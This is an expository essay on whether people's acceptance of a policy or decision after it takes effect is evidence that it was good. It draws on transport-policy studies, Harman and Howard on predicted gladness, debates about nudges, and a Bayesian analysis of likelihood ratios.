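# Would people have accepted the opposite change? Testing whether acceptance after a change is evidence for it

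## The argument that acceptance proves nothing if the opposite would also be accepted

People often oppose a change before it happens and accept it afterwards. Drivers object to a charge for entering the city centre, but a few years later they want to keep it. A child hates piano lessons but is glad of them at thirty. Supporters of such a change often cite this turnaround as evidence that the change was probably good.

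One objection is that people get used to most things, so they might have accepted the opposite change too. If so, their acceptance could not show which change was better. A *symmetry test* checks this objection by comparing acceptance of a change once it is in place with the acceptance the opposite change would have received. If the two are the same, the result is called *equal acceptance*.

Researchers have recorded the shift from opposition to acceptance most often in transport. In *Controversial policies*, Van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld (2023) looked for studies that measured support for a contested transport policy before and after it took effect. All the studies they found concerned road pricing, except one on a 20 mph speed limit in Edinburgh, and support rose every time. In Stockholm it rose from under 30% to almost 70%. A review of public health measures, *Acceptability of policies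 targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, similarly found that intrusive policies start out less popular and gain acceptance with time. Van Wee and colleagues do not conclude from the rise in support that the policies were good. They also discuss only policies that people generally judge well in hindsight, so the studies they collected are little help in finding out what happens to support for a bad policy.

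### The street and the critic's premises

Suppose a town closes its main street to cars even though most residents oppose the plan. A year later, 70% accept the closure, and the council cites the figure as proof that it chose well. A critic replies that if the council had widened the street for cars instead, 70% would have accepted the widening a year later.

The council's reasoning has some merit. Before the closure, a driver knows exactly how much time the detour will add, while the benefit of a quiet street is vague. Van Wee and colleagues suggest that this happens with many contested policies, though they call the idea speculative. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that people can find a change better than they expected. If that happened in the town, the residents who changed their minds did so because they learned something, and their later opinion deserves more weight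 than their earlier one.

The critic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Had the town widened the street instead, the same share of residents would have accepted the widening.
2. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
3. So the residents' acceptance of the closure is no evidence that closing the street was better than widening it.

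The claim about widening is empirical. It could be true of this town and false of the next, so reasoning alone cannot settle it. The claim about evidence is a general rule that applies beyond streets. For example, a smoke alarm that sounds all day, whether or not there is a fire, gives no warning of fire.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises without a further assumption, because they compare different things. The claim about widening compares two changes in the town as it actually is, while the rule about evidence compares a situation in which closing the street was the better choice with one in which it was the worse. Suppose residents accept the closure because it went well, and would have turned against it if the shops had emptied. Suppose they would also have accepted a widening, but out of habit, since few people campaign against a road that is already there. Both changes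 would then get 70% acceptance, but acceptance of the closure would still be evidence for it, because fewer people would have accepted a bad closure.

To rule this out, the critic has to assume that acceptance does not depend on which change is better, so about 70% would have accepted the closure even if it had been the worse of the two. This assumption is easy to miss because "they would have accepted anything" combines it with the claim about widening.

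Some research in psychology lends support to the critic. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applies the psychologist Kristin Laurin's work to New York's congestion charge, and predicts that drivers will come to see the fee more kindly "regardless of how it impacts their commute in practice". That is close to what the critic has to assume. But the article predicts a view that is "at least" slightly more charitable. Attitudes could soften slightly whatever the results, and the results could still make a much larger difference. The size of the shift also varies by issue. The article notes that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

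Even if the argument holds, it shows only that acceptance is no evidence for the *comparative claim*, that the closure was better than the widening. The council might be making the more modest *tolerability claim*, that the closure is good enough to live with, wherever it ranks among the alternatives. Acceptance could still support that claim, because even if 70% of the town would have accepted either street, perhaps only 10% would have accepted a rubbish tip.

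The published argument closest to the critic's is about parents. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks whether a parent can justify a decision by predicting that the child will one day be glad of it, meaning that the child will prefer that things went as they did. She argues that the prediction justifies nothing by itself, and that the parent also has to ask how the child would have felt about the alternative. If the child would reasonably be glad either way, the parent has to decide on other grounds. Howard cautions that one option may still be better than the other, and this caution also applies to the street.

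### What the 70% might mean

A figure for "acceptance" can cover several attitudes, and the council's inference is only as good as the question behind its survey. The town could separate them like this:

| Attitude | What it amounts to | What to ask residents |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Willing to keep the closure now that it exists | "Are you willing for the street to stay closed to cars?" |
| Endorsement | Judges that making the change was justified | "Was the council right to close the street?" |
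| Resignation | Would undo the closure, but thinks this impossible or not worth the fight | "If the council could reopen the street tomorrow at no cost, would you want it to?" |
| Silence | Gives no sign either way | Offer "no opinion" as an answer, and count the people who never replied |

When a bad decision turns out well, people may accept the result without endorsing the decision. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. Similarly, a resident of the town may enjoy the quiet street and still believe that the council was wrong to override the public.

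Resignation is harder to separate from acceptance, because a resigned resident may well tick "willing". Howard uses "acceptance" broadly enough to include people who put up with an arrangement they think unjust because they can imagine nothing better or would lose too much by rejecting it. The question about free reopening is meant to identify these people, but it will do so imperfectly, since someone who mildly prefers the old street but would never ask for it back is a borderline case. If half of the council's 70% turned out to be resigned, only 35% of the town would accept the closure, and the council's case would be weak even without the critic's objection. The objection is interesting when the 70% are people who would keep the closure even if reopening were free.

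People's behaviour after a change is a poor substitute for asking them whether they approve of it. Van Wee and colleagues report that seatbelt use rose steeply in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands once the law required it, but they also stress the role of enforcement and education. A driver who buckles up may approve of the law or may only want to avoid a fine.

The critic can make the same argument about endorsement, which is stronger than acceptance, if residents would also have said the council was right after a widening.

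### Judgements before and after, and the one nobody sees

Since opinion changed, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later opinion counts. Road pricing researchers such as Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, call the attitude before a policy takes effect "acceptability" and the attitude afterwards "acceptance".

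The same problem arises for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that the phrase leaves open when they are to judge. His example is Jonathan, who likes to talk on the phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings puts him off. Afterwards he is glad he stopped and cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised a sharper version of the worry, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it altered what they value. Pettigrew (2022) takes up this version in *Nudging for changing selves*.

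Residents' judgements before and after the closure are both influenced by what they are used to. Beforehand, they have to predict what the closed street will be like, and their habits were formed when it was open. A year later they know what it is like, but living with it has also shaped their habits and tastes. The later judgement is better informed, but that is a reason to prefer it only to the extent that information, rather than those new habits and tastes, changed their minds.

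The symmetry test requires four judgements from residents. A surveyor could collect their opinions of a closure and of a widening before the street was changed, and their opinion of the closure after living with it. Nobody can collect the fourth, their opinion of the widening after living with that, because the town closed the street. Philosophical examples avoid this problem by stipulating the missing judgement. Sunstein describes a woman whose employer or insurer has enrolled her by default in a cheap health plan, which she prefers, and then a parallel world in which she is enrolled in an expensive one and prefers that.

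Researchers can ask people to imagine the opposite change, with mixed results. *Controversial policies* describes a case from the neighbourhood of one of its authors, where the municipality proposed to make a two-way road one-way for motor traffic. Many residents protested about the detour. Van Wee and colleagues asked some of them whether they would support making the road two-way if it had been one-way for decades. Several did not know, mainly because two-way traffic would bring more noise, pollution and danger. This is an anecdote about a few neighbours, and the question concerned undoing a change, which differs from accepting its opposite. Still, people who had been sure of their view became unsure when asked to imagine a different starting point.

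### Status quo bias and rationalization

Sometimes one group of people accepts an arrangement while another group accepts its opposite. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Anyone who saw only one group's answers would conclude that people preferred that group's service. However, the two groups may have differed in ways that suited them to the service they had, so the nearly identical percentages do not prove that either group would have been as content with the other's service.

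This pattern is usually called *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour an arrangement because it is already in place. Bostrom and Ord reserve the term for cases in which the preference is a mistake, since growing fond of what one has is not necessarily a mistake. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for the various ways in which a drug's legal status shapes opinion on whether it should be legal, including through what people get to hear about its users.

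*Rationalization* means adjusting one's judgement to feel better about what has happened or cannot be avoided. According to Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization*, people who rationalize the status quo recast it in an exaggeratedly positive light. Rationalization could produce a status quo bias, as could fear of losing what one has.

Neither tendency is enough to establish the critic's claim about widening. Suppose any street plan gains twenty points of acceptance once it is in place. A closure that would otherwise have had 50% acceptance gets 70%, and a widening that would otherwise have had 30% gets 50%. The bias is large, but the closure is still more accepted than the widening. The critic needs the two changes to be equally accepted, which is a stronger claim than that both gain acceptance from being in place.

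### Two weaker objections

The critic's argument applies to residents who answer freely and mean what they say. People who distrust acceptance after a change often object instead that somebody pressured the residents into it. Perhaps shopkeepers feared losing their licences if they complained. That would be a good reason to discount the survey, but it depends on a particular fact about the town, and an anonymous survey might remove the problem.

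In a subtler version, the pressure changes what people sincerely think. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon a philosophical belief and afterwards sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought the endorsement irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks Rawls dismissed it too quickly, because a great deal depends on whether the treatment simply implanted the approval or the patient came to hold values she can defend with reasons of her own. The critic of the street closure doesn't need to settle this dispute about how an attitude arose, since residents with good reasons for liking the closure might have had equally good reasons for liking a wider road.

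The other complaint is that residents accept the closure only because they have forgotten how convenient the old street was. People's memories do change in this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes a study of smokers in Ontario. Shortly before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin asked them how much of their smoking they did in various places. Smokers she asked again after the ban took effect gave lower figures for their past smoking in the banned places than they had the first time. Those she asked again just before the ban took effect did not change their answers.

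Forgetting cannot fully explain acceptance, though. In another of Laurin's studies, San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more favourable to it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before, and a week is too short a time to forget bottled water. A council can also correct forgetting with old photographs and a table of former journey times. A resident who has studied both, and remembers the old street perfectly, may accept the closure and might still have accepted the widening.

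## Personal decisions that people would be glad of either way

Closing a street may change some of the residents' habits and tastes, but it leaves most of what they care about unchanged. Some personal decisions change more. A parent who chooses a school or an operation for a child influences the values that the child will later use, as an adult, to judge that choice. Philosophers have studied such decisions closely, partly because the person would often be glad whichever way the decision went.

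### Consent that arrives later

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought a child's later approval could justify a parent's decision. In a 1983 passage that Howard quotes, he described parental paternalism as a wager that children will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions on them. He called this "future-oriented consent". This defence also limits parents' power, because parents can use it only if they have reason to expect that the child will eventually see the point.

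Howard asks about future endorsement instead of future consent, because it is doubtful whether anyone can consent to something that has already happened. She sees why the idea appeals to parents. Parents who disagree with their neighbours about home schooling can appeal to what their own child will come to think, without first settling which kind of education is best. Hearing parents of a deaf child can ask deaf adults how they feel about their lives, and so predict attitudes they could not have imagined.

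Rawls describes a psychiatrist whose treatment causes the patient to approve of it later. If asked why the treatment is permissible, he says that the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping, because explaining what caused the approval does nothing to justify the treatment. Piano lessons don't have this problem, because an adult who came to love music through them can give reasons for being glad of them.

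### Harman's paper, deaf baby and teenage mother

Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with a small decision of her own, whether to spend the evening working on a philosophy paper or go to a film. If she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, so she concludes that she should work. This reasoning looks sound here but gives strange results in other cases.

In one of her cases, the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve and can help deaf people perceive speech. They have deaf friends who value their lives and would not want to have been different. If the parents decline the implant, they expect Stevie to become a happy deaf adult whom they love as he is, and they will be glad they declined. By the reasoning that worked for the paper, they should decline.

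In another case, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that it exists. The same reasoning implies that she should conceive now, a conclusion Harman considers plainly wrong.

Some gladness is easy to dismiss because there is something wrong with the gladness itself. Harman imagines a drug that would make her happy with terrible choices, and an expedition that would give her misleading evidence of a great discovery. The young mother's gladness has no such flaw. She can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her daughter out of existence.

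Harman suggests that the reasoning depends on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and will then be in no worse a position to judge facts or values.

Philosophers have defended a similar principle for beliefs. If your future self will know at least as much as you do, you can treat her as an expert and believe now what she will believe. Harman argues that this may work for beliefs because the standard for a belief is always the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as we come to love different people. The girl can predict everything about her future love for the child, but at fourteen she does not yet love the child, and without that love she has no good reason to prefer conceiving now.

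Love may not be the only thing that changes reasonable preferences in this way. Harman borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, anyone would choose the Sunday operation. But a patient who wakes on Sunday and can't remember whether the operation has happened will hope it was the more painful one on Saturday, because then it is over. Harman finds it plausible that both preferences are reasonable, although the patient has learned nothing new about which operation is worse.

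Harman finds the same mistake in a public argument. Some deaf adults say they are glad, and reasonably so, that nobody cured their deafness, and conclude that nobody should cure it in babies. Harman agrees that their preference is reasonable, but says it depends on a character that a baby has not yet developed. She also believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear, though her criticism of the argument does not depend on this belief. Howard rejects the belief and notes that many deaf people object to the word "cure".

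### What the contradiction leaves unexplained

Harman in effect applied the symmetry test to a single person. Suppose the girl waits and has a different child, Tommy, in her twenties. She is glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. The same reasoning therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting. These conclusions can't both be right, so the reasoning must fail in at least one case.

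She thinks the test reveals a mistake but does not show which of the two conclusions is wrong, or why the same reasoning seems fine when the choice is between a paper and a film.

Harman weakens the conclusions to show that the reasoning has a flaw besides the contradiction. Suppose the girl concludes only that it would be reasonable to conceive now and reasonable to wait. These conclusions are compatible, and people often say you can't go wrong with such choices. Yet Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now.

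Harman's own explanation is that the gladness has different causes in the two cases. She will be glad that she worked on the paper because working makes things go better, which is also why she should work. Her gladness is therefore a sign that working is the right choice. The girl would be glad because she would love her child, and she would love the child even if having it so young was a serious mistake. The critic of the street closure had to assume, similarly, that the residents' acceptance does not depend on which change is better.

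So Harman treats predicted gladness as a reason to believe that one should do something, but one that other facts can defeat. Her list of defeaters, which she calls partial, has four entries:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would result from misleading evidence.
- It would arise from love for someone or attachment to them.
- It would arise from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

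A person who overlooks an obvious defeater is reasoning badly, but if she had no way of knowing about it, she has reasoned well and been unlucky.

Harman rejects the natural suggestion that one should break the tie by choosing whatever one would be *more* glad of. Harman's example is a mother of four who is only just coping. If she has a fifth child, she and the other four will all be considerably worse off, but she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she stops at four, she will be glad only in the mild way that people are glad of a sensible decision, because, Harman says, prudence doesn't stir the same passion as love. The suggestion therefore implies that she should have the fifth child.

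When a person would be glad either way, Harman thinks the decision should usually depend on which option is better in all the ways the person should care about when choosing. On this basis, Harman concludes that the girl should wait and that Stevie's parents should choose the implant, though the second conclusion depends on her disputed view of deafness.

### Howard's comparison of the alternatives

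Howard agrees that the argument about Stevie is bad, but she disagrees about why. She thinks the mistake is to look at only one of the possible futures, and that this can mislead people even when love and changes of character play no part.

Howard changes Harman's example so that the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend instead of a film. Harman would be glad to have made progress on the paper, but she would also be glad to have seen her friend, and neither evening would change who she is. Her gladness about the paper therefore doesn't show that working was the better choice. Howard argues that the original example was convincing only because readers assumed Harman would regret going to the film.

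Howard concludes that predicted gladness by itself is not even a defeasible reason for a choice. She also worries that Harman's defeaters rule out too much. Piano lessons, camping trips and throwing away a tattered security blanket can shape who a child becomes, so on Harman's account a parent could not defend them by predicting that the child will be glad.

The two philosophers also answer different questions. Harman asks what a person should do, all things considered, whereas Howard asks whether a decision is a permissible way to treat someone else. A parent's decision can be permissible without being the best one for the child. Howard describes a deaf single mother who believes her son would benefit most from an implant. Doctors advise that children with implants be raised in spoken language, but she has cultural and economic reasons to use only sign language at home. Howard thinks it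 at least appears reasonable for her to decline the implant.

Howard takes one case from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously wrong to do this, even if he had correctly predicted his son's gratitude. She wants to explain why in terms that even someone who prizes a clown's walk could accept, so she avoids saying that it is worse to walk like a clown.

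Howard uses the political theorist Jon Elster's idea of an *adaptive preference*. When people lose options, they may unconsciously come to prefer something they can still have. Such a preference is unreliable because of how it formed, even if its object is good. The father has to admit that breaking his son's legs will greatly reduce the lives open to the boy, since he does it to make him a clown. He therefore cannot tell whether the son's later gladness will reflect the value of clowning or only a way of coping with the options left. The son will also be glad if his father leaves his legs alone, and the father will have no similar reason to doubt that gladness. Howard concludes that the son's future attitudes can justify leaving his legs alone but cannot justify breaking them.

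She thinks Stevie's case is different. His mother can reasonably deny that growing up deaf with sign language would significantly reduce his options, because many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how others treat them, so she has little reason to suspect that his gladness would be adaptive. But he would also reasonably be glad of an implant, so his predicted attitudes do not determine whether she should choose one.

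Comparing futures explains less here than Howard's summary suggests, because the clown's son would be glad either way, just like Stevie. To separate the two cases, we have to distrust one of the son's two attitudes, and that depends on a claim about how many options he has lost. Someone who agrees with Harman that deafness closes off important possibilities might distrust Stevie's gladness for the same reason, though Harman herself considers that gladness perfectly reasonable. Howard wanted to avoid judging which life is better, but parents who use her method still have to judge which life leaves more options open.

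A person can also regret both options. At the start of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, Milo longs to be out of school when he is there and to be back when he is not, so he will have regrets either way. We shouldn't infer from his regret about one option that he should take the other. There may still be good reasons to send him to school, such as that it is good for him, but his predicted attitudes are not among them.

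Howard therefore proposes replacing "you'll be glad I did it" with a two-part rule, under which a decision on someone's behalf is justified if that person would reasonably be glad of it *and* would reasonably have regretted the opposite decision. The rule also applies to decisions about oneself. It supports working on the paper if the alternative is seeing a film that Harman would regret, but it gives no verdict if the alternative is seeing an old friend, or in the cases of Stevie and Milo. Howard notes that it doesn't cover the clown case either, because the son would regret neither decision, which is why she needs the separate argument about adaptive preferences.

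She thinks it would be a mistake to compare how glad the person would be of each option, because the decision shapes the values by which the person will judge it.

If a person would reasonably be glad of either decision, the choice between them has to rest on other grounds. Some advocates for deaf children accept that a child would reasonably be glad of a cochlear implant, but believe that giving one early harms the child and disrespects deaf people. The child's predicted gladness does not refute this view, though the view may still be wrong.

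### A possible exception to the rule

Harman had already considered a rule very like Howard's, and none of her examples was a counterexample to it. The rule doesn't settle the choice when a person would be glad either way, so it avoids the mistakes about the teenage mother and the deaf baby. But her examples made her suspicious of it. If love can make a person reasonably glad of the worse option, perhaps some kind of aversion could make a person reasonably regret the better one. If both were true of the same person, following the rule would lead them to choose the worse option.

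Harman looked for an example and did not find a convincing one. Torture is horrible enough to make someone wish she had chosen differently, but it is hard to think of a case in which choosing it would be best for her and she would still reasonably regret it. If she accepted torture to save her child's life, for instance, she could hardly regret the choice. Howard reports that Harman rejects the two-part rule, but Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist.

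### Nudges in parallel worlds

Governments and employers face a version of this problem when they use nudges. Thaler and Sunstein meant their "as judged by themselves" standard to keep planners from imposing their own ideas of a good life. The economist Robert Sugden objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the standard. He agrees that it makes sense when people admit that they lack self-control and want help. In other cases, the planner has to guess at "latent" preferences, which people would reveal if they were fully informed and made no errors. Sugden doubts that people have stable preferences of this kind.

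Sunstein replied that many nudges help people do what they already want, like text messages that remind a heart patient to take his medicine. He conceded that other cases are harder, such as the woman who would prefer whichever health plan she was enrolled in. Another is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about having an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he could lose by refusing, and Thomas agrees. Had the doctor advised against it, stressing what he could lose by going ahead, Thomas would have agreed with that too. Because he would accept either piece of advice, the doctor cannot use his acceptance to decide which to give.

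Sunstein argues that the standard is still useful in such cases because it rules out some options. He imagines a cafeteria customer, Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie meals. Her employer then makes salads and fruit easier to reach, and she chooses those and enjoys them just as much. If she had disliked the salads, the new layout would have failed the standard. On this view, her approval supports the tolerability claim, that the layout is good enough, but doesn't show that it is the best one.

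Sunstein would choose among the remaining options by either investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people prefer when they have to make an active choice. Economists have methods for estimating such preferences when choices depend on the default. The approach seems better suited to health insurance than to parenthood, because someone can understand both insurance plans without spending years under each.

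Sugden (2017), in a rejoinder with the same title as Sunstein's paper, questions whether Thomas's approval would last even within one world. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation but, shortly before it begins, reads a medical website that emphasises the risks and wishes he had refused. If the presentation of the facts could change his mind before the decision, it can do so again afterwards. A survey might find him satisfied in both worlds only because of when he was asked in each.

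Sugden argues that if a person's judgement varies with the context, it cannot determine which context the person should choose in. He offers no tie-breaker, but points out that a planner who relies on expert assessments of welfare instead can be accused of claiming to know what is best for everyone. Thaler has emphatically denied making that claim.

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object that approval after a nudge can license manipulation. They discuss a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias, on the grounds that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much food. Its proponents reported that customers were just as satisfied with small plates. But any plate size may suggest a normal amount to eat, so the small plates might have introduced a new bias instead of removing an old one. The customers' satisfaction cannot show which happened.

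Fabian and Dold would rely on what they call agentic preferences. People develop these by trying to become the kind of person they want to be, noticing how it feels, and adjusting their aims. Someone who dreams of being an astronaut but keeps skipping the gym and loves her astrochemistry course may discover that she would rather do research on Earth. Such preferences should be fairly stable however the cafeteria is laid out. They help less with a decision like having a child, because much of the relevant experience comes only after the choice.

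L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people's values in this way *transformative*. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that Thaler and Sunstein's standard is indeterminate for such decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that welfare criteria may resolve the matter, but acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be measured on a common scale.

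### Weighing the values of different selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, and holds that someone making a decision acts on behalf of all of them. To calculate an answer, he asks how much each self values the life in question, gives each self a weight, and adds up the results.

He illustrates the method with two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers are his own and show how much each self values each life:

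| Case | Self | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent | After staying child-free | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | After staying child-free | 120 | 128 |

Happy Parent would be glad either way. She slightly prefers a child-free life and would still prefer it if she stayed child-free, but she would love being a parent if she became one. Adopting is worth 8 by her present values and 128 by the values she would have as a parent. If she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, the value of adopting is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying child-free is worth 12 whatever the weights, because her values wouldn't change. Adopting therefore has the higher value, even though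 her present self prefers not to adopt. Staying child-free would have the higher value only if she gave her present self more than about 97% of the weight.

Unhappy Parent slightly prefers to adopt, and after adopting would still prefer having the child to not having it. But she would value her life much less than she does now. With the same weights, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free. By this calculation, she should not adopt, even though she wants to now and would be glad of it later. Pettigrew uses the case to show that asking people whether they approve both before and after a nudge is not enough.

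The case is also a problem for Howard's rule. In Unhappy Parent, the woman would be glad to have adopted and would regret not adopting, so the rule supports adopting. If Pettigrew is right that she would do better to stay child-free, this is the kind of exception Harman was looking for, although it involves no aversion. A defender of the rule could reply that the regret is unreasonable, since the woman knows how little she would value her life as a parent. Pettigrew describes the regret as slight but does not call it unreasonable.

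His method may also avoid the difficulty about the fifth child. Suppose the mother of four values her present life at 100 and a life with five children at 90. After a fifth birth she would value her life at 60, and the life without that child at only 10. Her preference for having the child would then be 50 points, compared with her present preference of 10 points for stopping at four. But whatever the weights, the five-child life gets a value between 60 and 90, below the 100 for her present life, so by this method she should stop at four. The method depends on how highly each self values the life she would actually be living, and the strength of her attachment to one child matters only so far as it affects that value.

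Pettigrew's method works only if different selves assign numbers on the same scale. Happy Parent's 128 must represent more than ten times the value of her earlier 12, although the two selves care about different things. Paul and Sunstein are unsure whether such a common scale exists. Without one, the method cannot be used to determine which life has the higher total.

Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly, or to a past self who made sacrifices for them. Beyond that they have some freedom, and can give less weight to a future self they hardly recognise as themselves. So two people with the same preferences could reasonably reach different decisions.

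When people would be glad either way, Pettigrew lets the weighted total decide. He allows a nudge only if the totals favour it both before and after, using the weights the person gives at each time. A government would have to work out those weights from what people say and how they have chosen in the past. Many people have never thought about how much their future selves should count, and Pettigrew would allow nudging them only if there is strong evidence that they would set their weights in the nudge's favour. If Happy Parent had not yet set her weights, and would have set them to favour staying child-free, the government should not nudge her into adopting, even though she would be delighted with the result.

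## What equal acceptance does to the weight of the evidence

Most of the people in Harman's and Howard's examples would be glad whichever way the decision went. A town's residents may react less predictably to a new street plan. They might come to accept a good plan somewhat more often than a bad one, and the more often they do, the stronger the evidence their acceptance gives that the plan is good.

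Suppose the council decides in advance to count a plan as accepted if at least 70% of residents are willing to keep it a year later. Let *b* be the probability that residents accept the plan if it is the better of the two, and *w* the probability that they accept it if it is the worse. "Better" has to be defined independently of later popularity, for example as fewer injuries and busier shops. Otherwise the calculation is circular.

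The *likelihood ratio* for the claim that the closure was better than the widening is b/w. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, we multiply the earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who starts out thinking the two plans are equally likely to be better should end with a probability of b/(b + w) that the closure was better.

Imagine 100 towns that have closed their main streets, and suppose that closing was the better plan in 50 of them.

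- If b = 0.8 and w = 0.2, residents accept the closure in 40 of the towns where it was better and in 10 of the towns where it was worse. So 40 of the 50 accepting towns chose well, and acceptance raises the probability from 50% to 80%.
- If b = 0.8 and w = 0.6, the numbers are 40 and 30. Acceptance raises the probability to 40 in 70, or 57%.
- If b and w are both 0.8, the numbers are 40 and 40, and the probability stays at 50%. It would also stay there if both were 0.3 or 0.99.

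When w is 0.6, residents usually accept even the worse plan, which is much of what the critic suspects. Their acceptance is still weak evidence for the closure, and it stops being evidence only when b equals w.

People who learn that a piece of evidence is worthless should return to the confidence they had before it, which need not be 50%. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a philosophy paper on what to do when we have reason to doubt our own judgement, illustrates this with eyesight. Someone is 80% confident that the wall in the next room is red. She goes in and it looks red, but then she learns that her colour vision does no better than chance. She should go back to 80%. Similarly, if traffic forecasts had made a councillor 80% confident in the closure before a poll, and a critic then showed that the poll was worthless, the councillor should go back to 80%, because the criticism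 doesn't affect the forecasts.

Nobody has records from 100 such towns, so b and w are partly guesswork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, the view that people should ask only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. By that standard, nobody could calculate anything about the street. A less strict view lets people use their own estimates and accept that they will get different ratios from the same poll. The calculation then shows what they disagree about. For example, a councillor who calls the poll strong evidence must believe that residents would probably have turned against a bad closure.

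### From equal acceptance to zero evidence

The critic's claim about widening doesn't by itself make b equal to w, because w concerns a bad *closure*. To connect the two, the critic has to assume that the only difference between the plans that affects acceptance is which one is better.

With that assumption, the argument works. Residents accept the better plan with probability b and the worse plan with probability w, whether the better plan is the closure or the widening. So if the two plans have the same chance of acceptance, b equals w, and the critic doesn't need to know which plan is better.

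The assumption also helps a critic who is sure about this town but has no opinion about b and w in general. Suppose b = 0.8 and w = 0.6, so that the poll on its own raises the probability from 50% to 57%. The critic then establishes that the widening would have passed the 70% mark too. Residents would therefore have accepted both the better plan and the worse one. This is equally likely whether the closure or the widening is the better plan, so the probability falls back to 50%.

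Without the assumption, the result of a symmetry test can mislead in both directions. The table puts numbers on the earlier case of residents who would accept a widening out of habit, and adds a town where people follow politicians:

| How residents decide | Plan | Chance they accept it if the closure is better | Chance they accept it if the widening is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge closures by results and accept roads out of habit | Closure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
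| They judge closures by results and accept roads out of habit | Widening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They go by which politician proposed the plan | Closure | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They go by which politician proposed the plan | Widening | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the closure is better in both towns. Where residents accept roads out of habit, both plans have a 0.8 chance of acceptance, so the test shows equal acceptance. But the likelihood ratio for the closure is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

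Where residents follow the politician, the closure has a 0.9 chance of being accepted and the widening only 0.5. This gap doesn't show that the closure is better. Residents would accept a bad closure as often as a good one, so the ratio is 1. Supporters who appeal to unequal acceptance therefore need the same assumption as the critic, that the two plans differ only in quality. This assumption is hard to meet, since real street plans usually also differ in cost, in who proposed them and in much else.

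### What a rejection would show

When residents accept nearly everything, we learn little about a plan from their acceptance, but we can still learn a good deal from a rejection. The likelihood ratio for a rejection is (1 − b)/(1 − w), where b and w are the probabilities that residents accept the better and the worse plan. If b is 0.95 and w is 0.90, residents reject the better plan 5% of the time and the worse plan 10% of the time. A rejection is therefore twice as likely if the council chose the worse plan.

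| b | w | Probability that the closure is better, after acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |

With b = 0.95 and w = 0.90, acceptance raises a 50% prior by about one percentage point, while rejection lowers it to 33%. The council would rarely see a rejection, because residents would reject only 7.5% of plans. The 33% figure is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If b were 0.93 instead of 0.95, a rejection would lower the probability only to 41%.

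Residents who come to like almost anything the council builds resemble an adviser who almost always backs the leader. Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that leaders can learn from a biased adviser, because an unexpected recommendation alerts them to a policy's harmful consequences.

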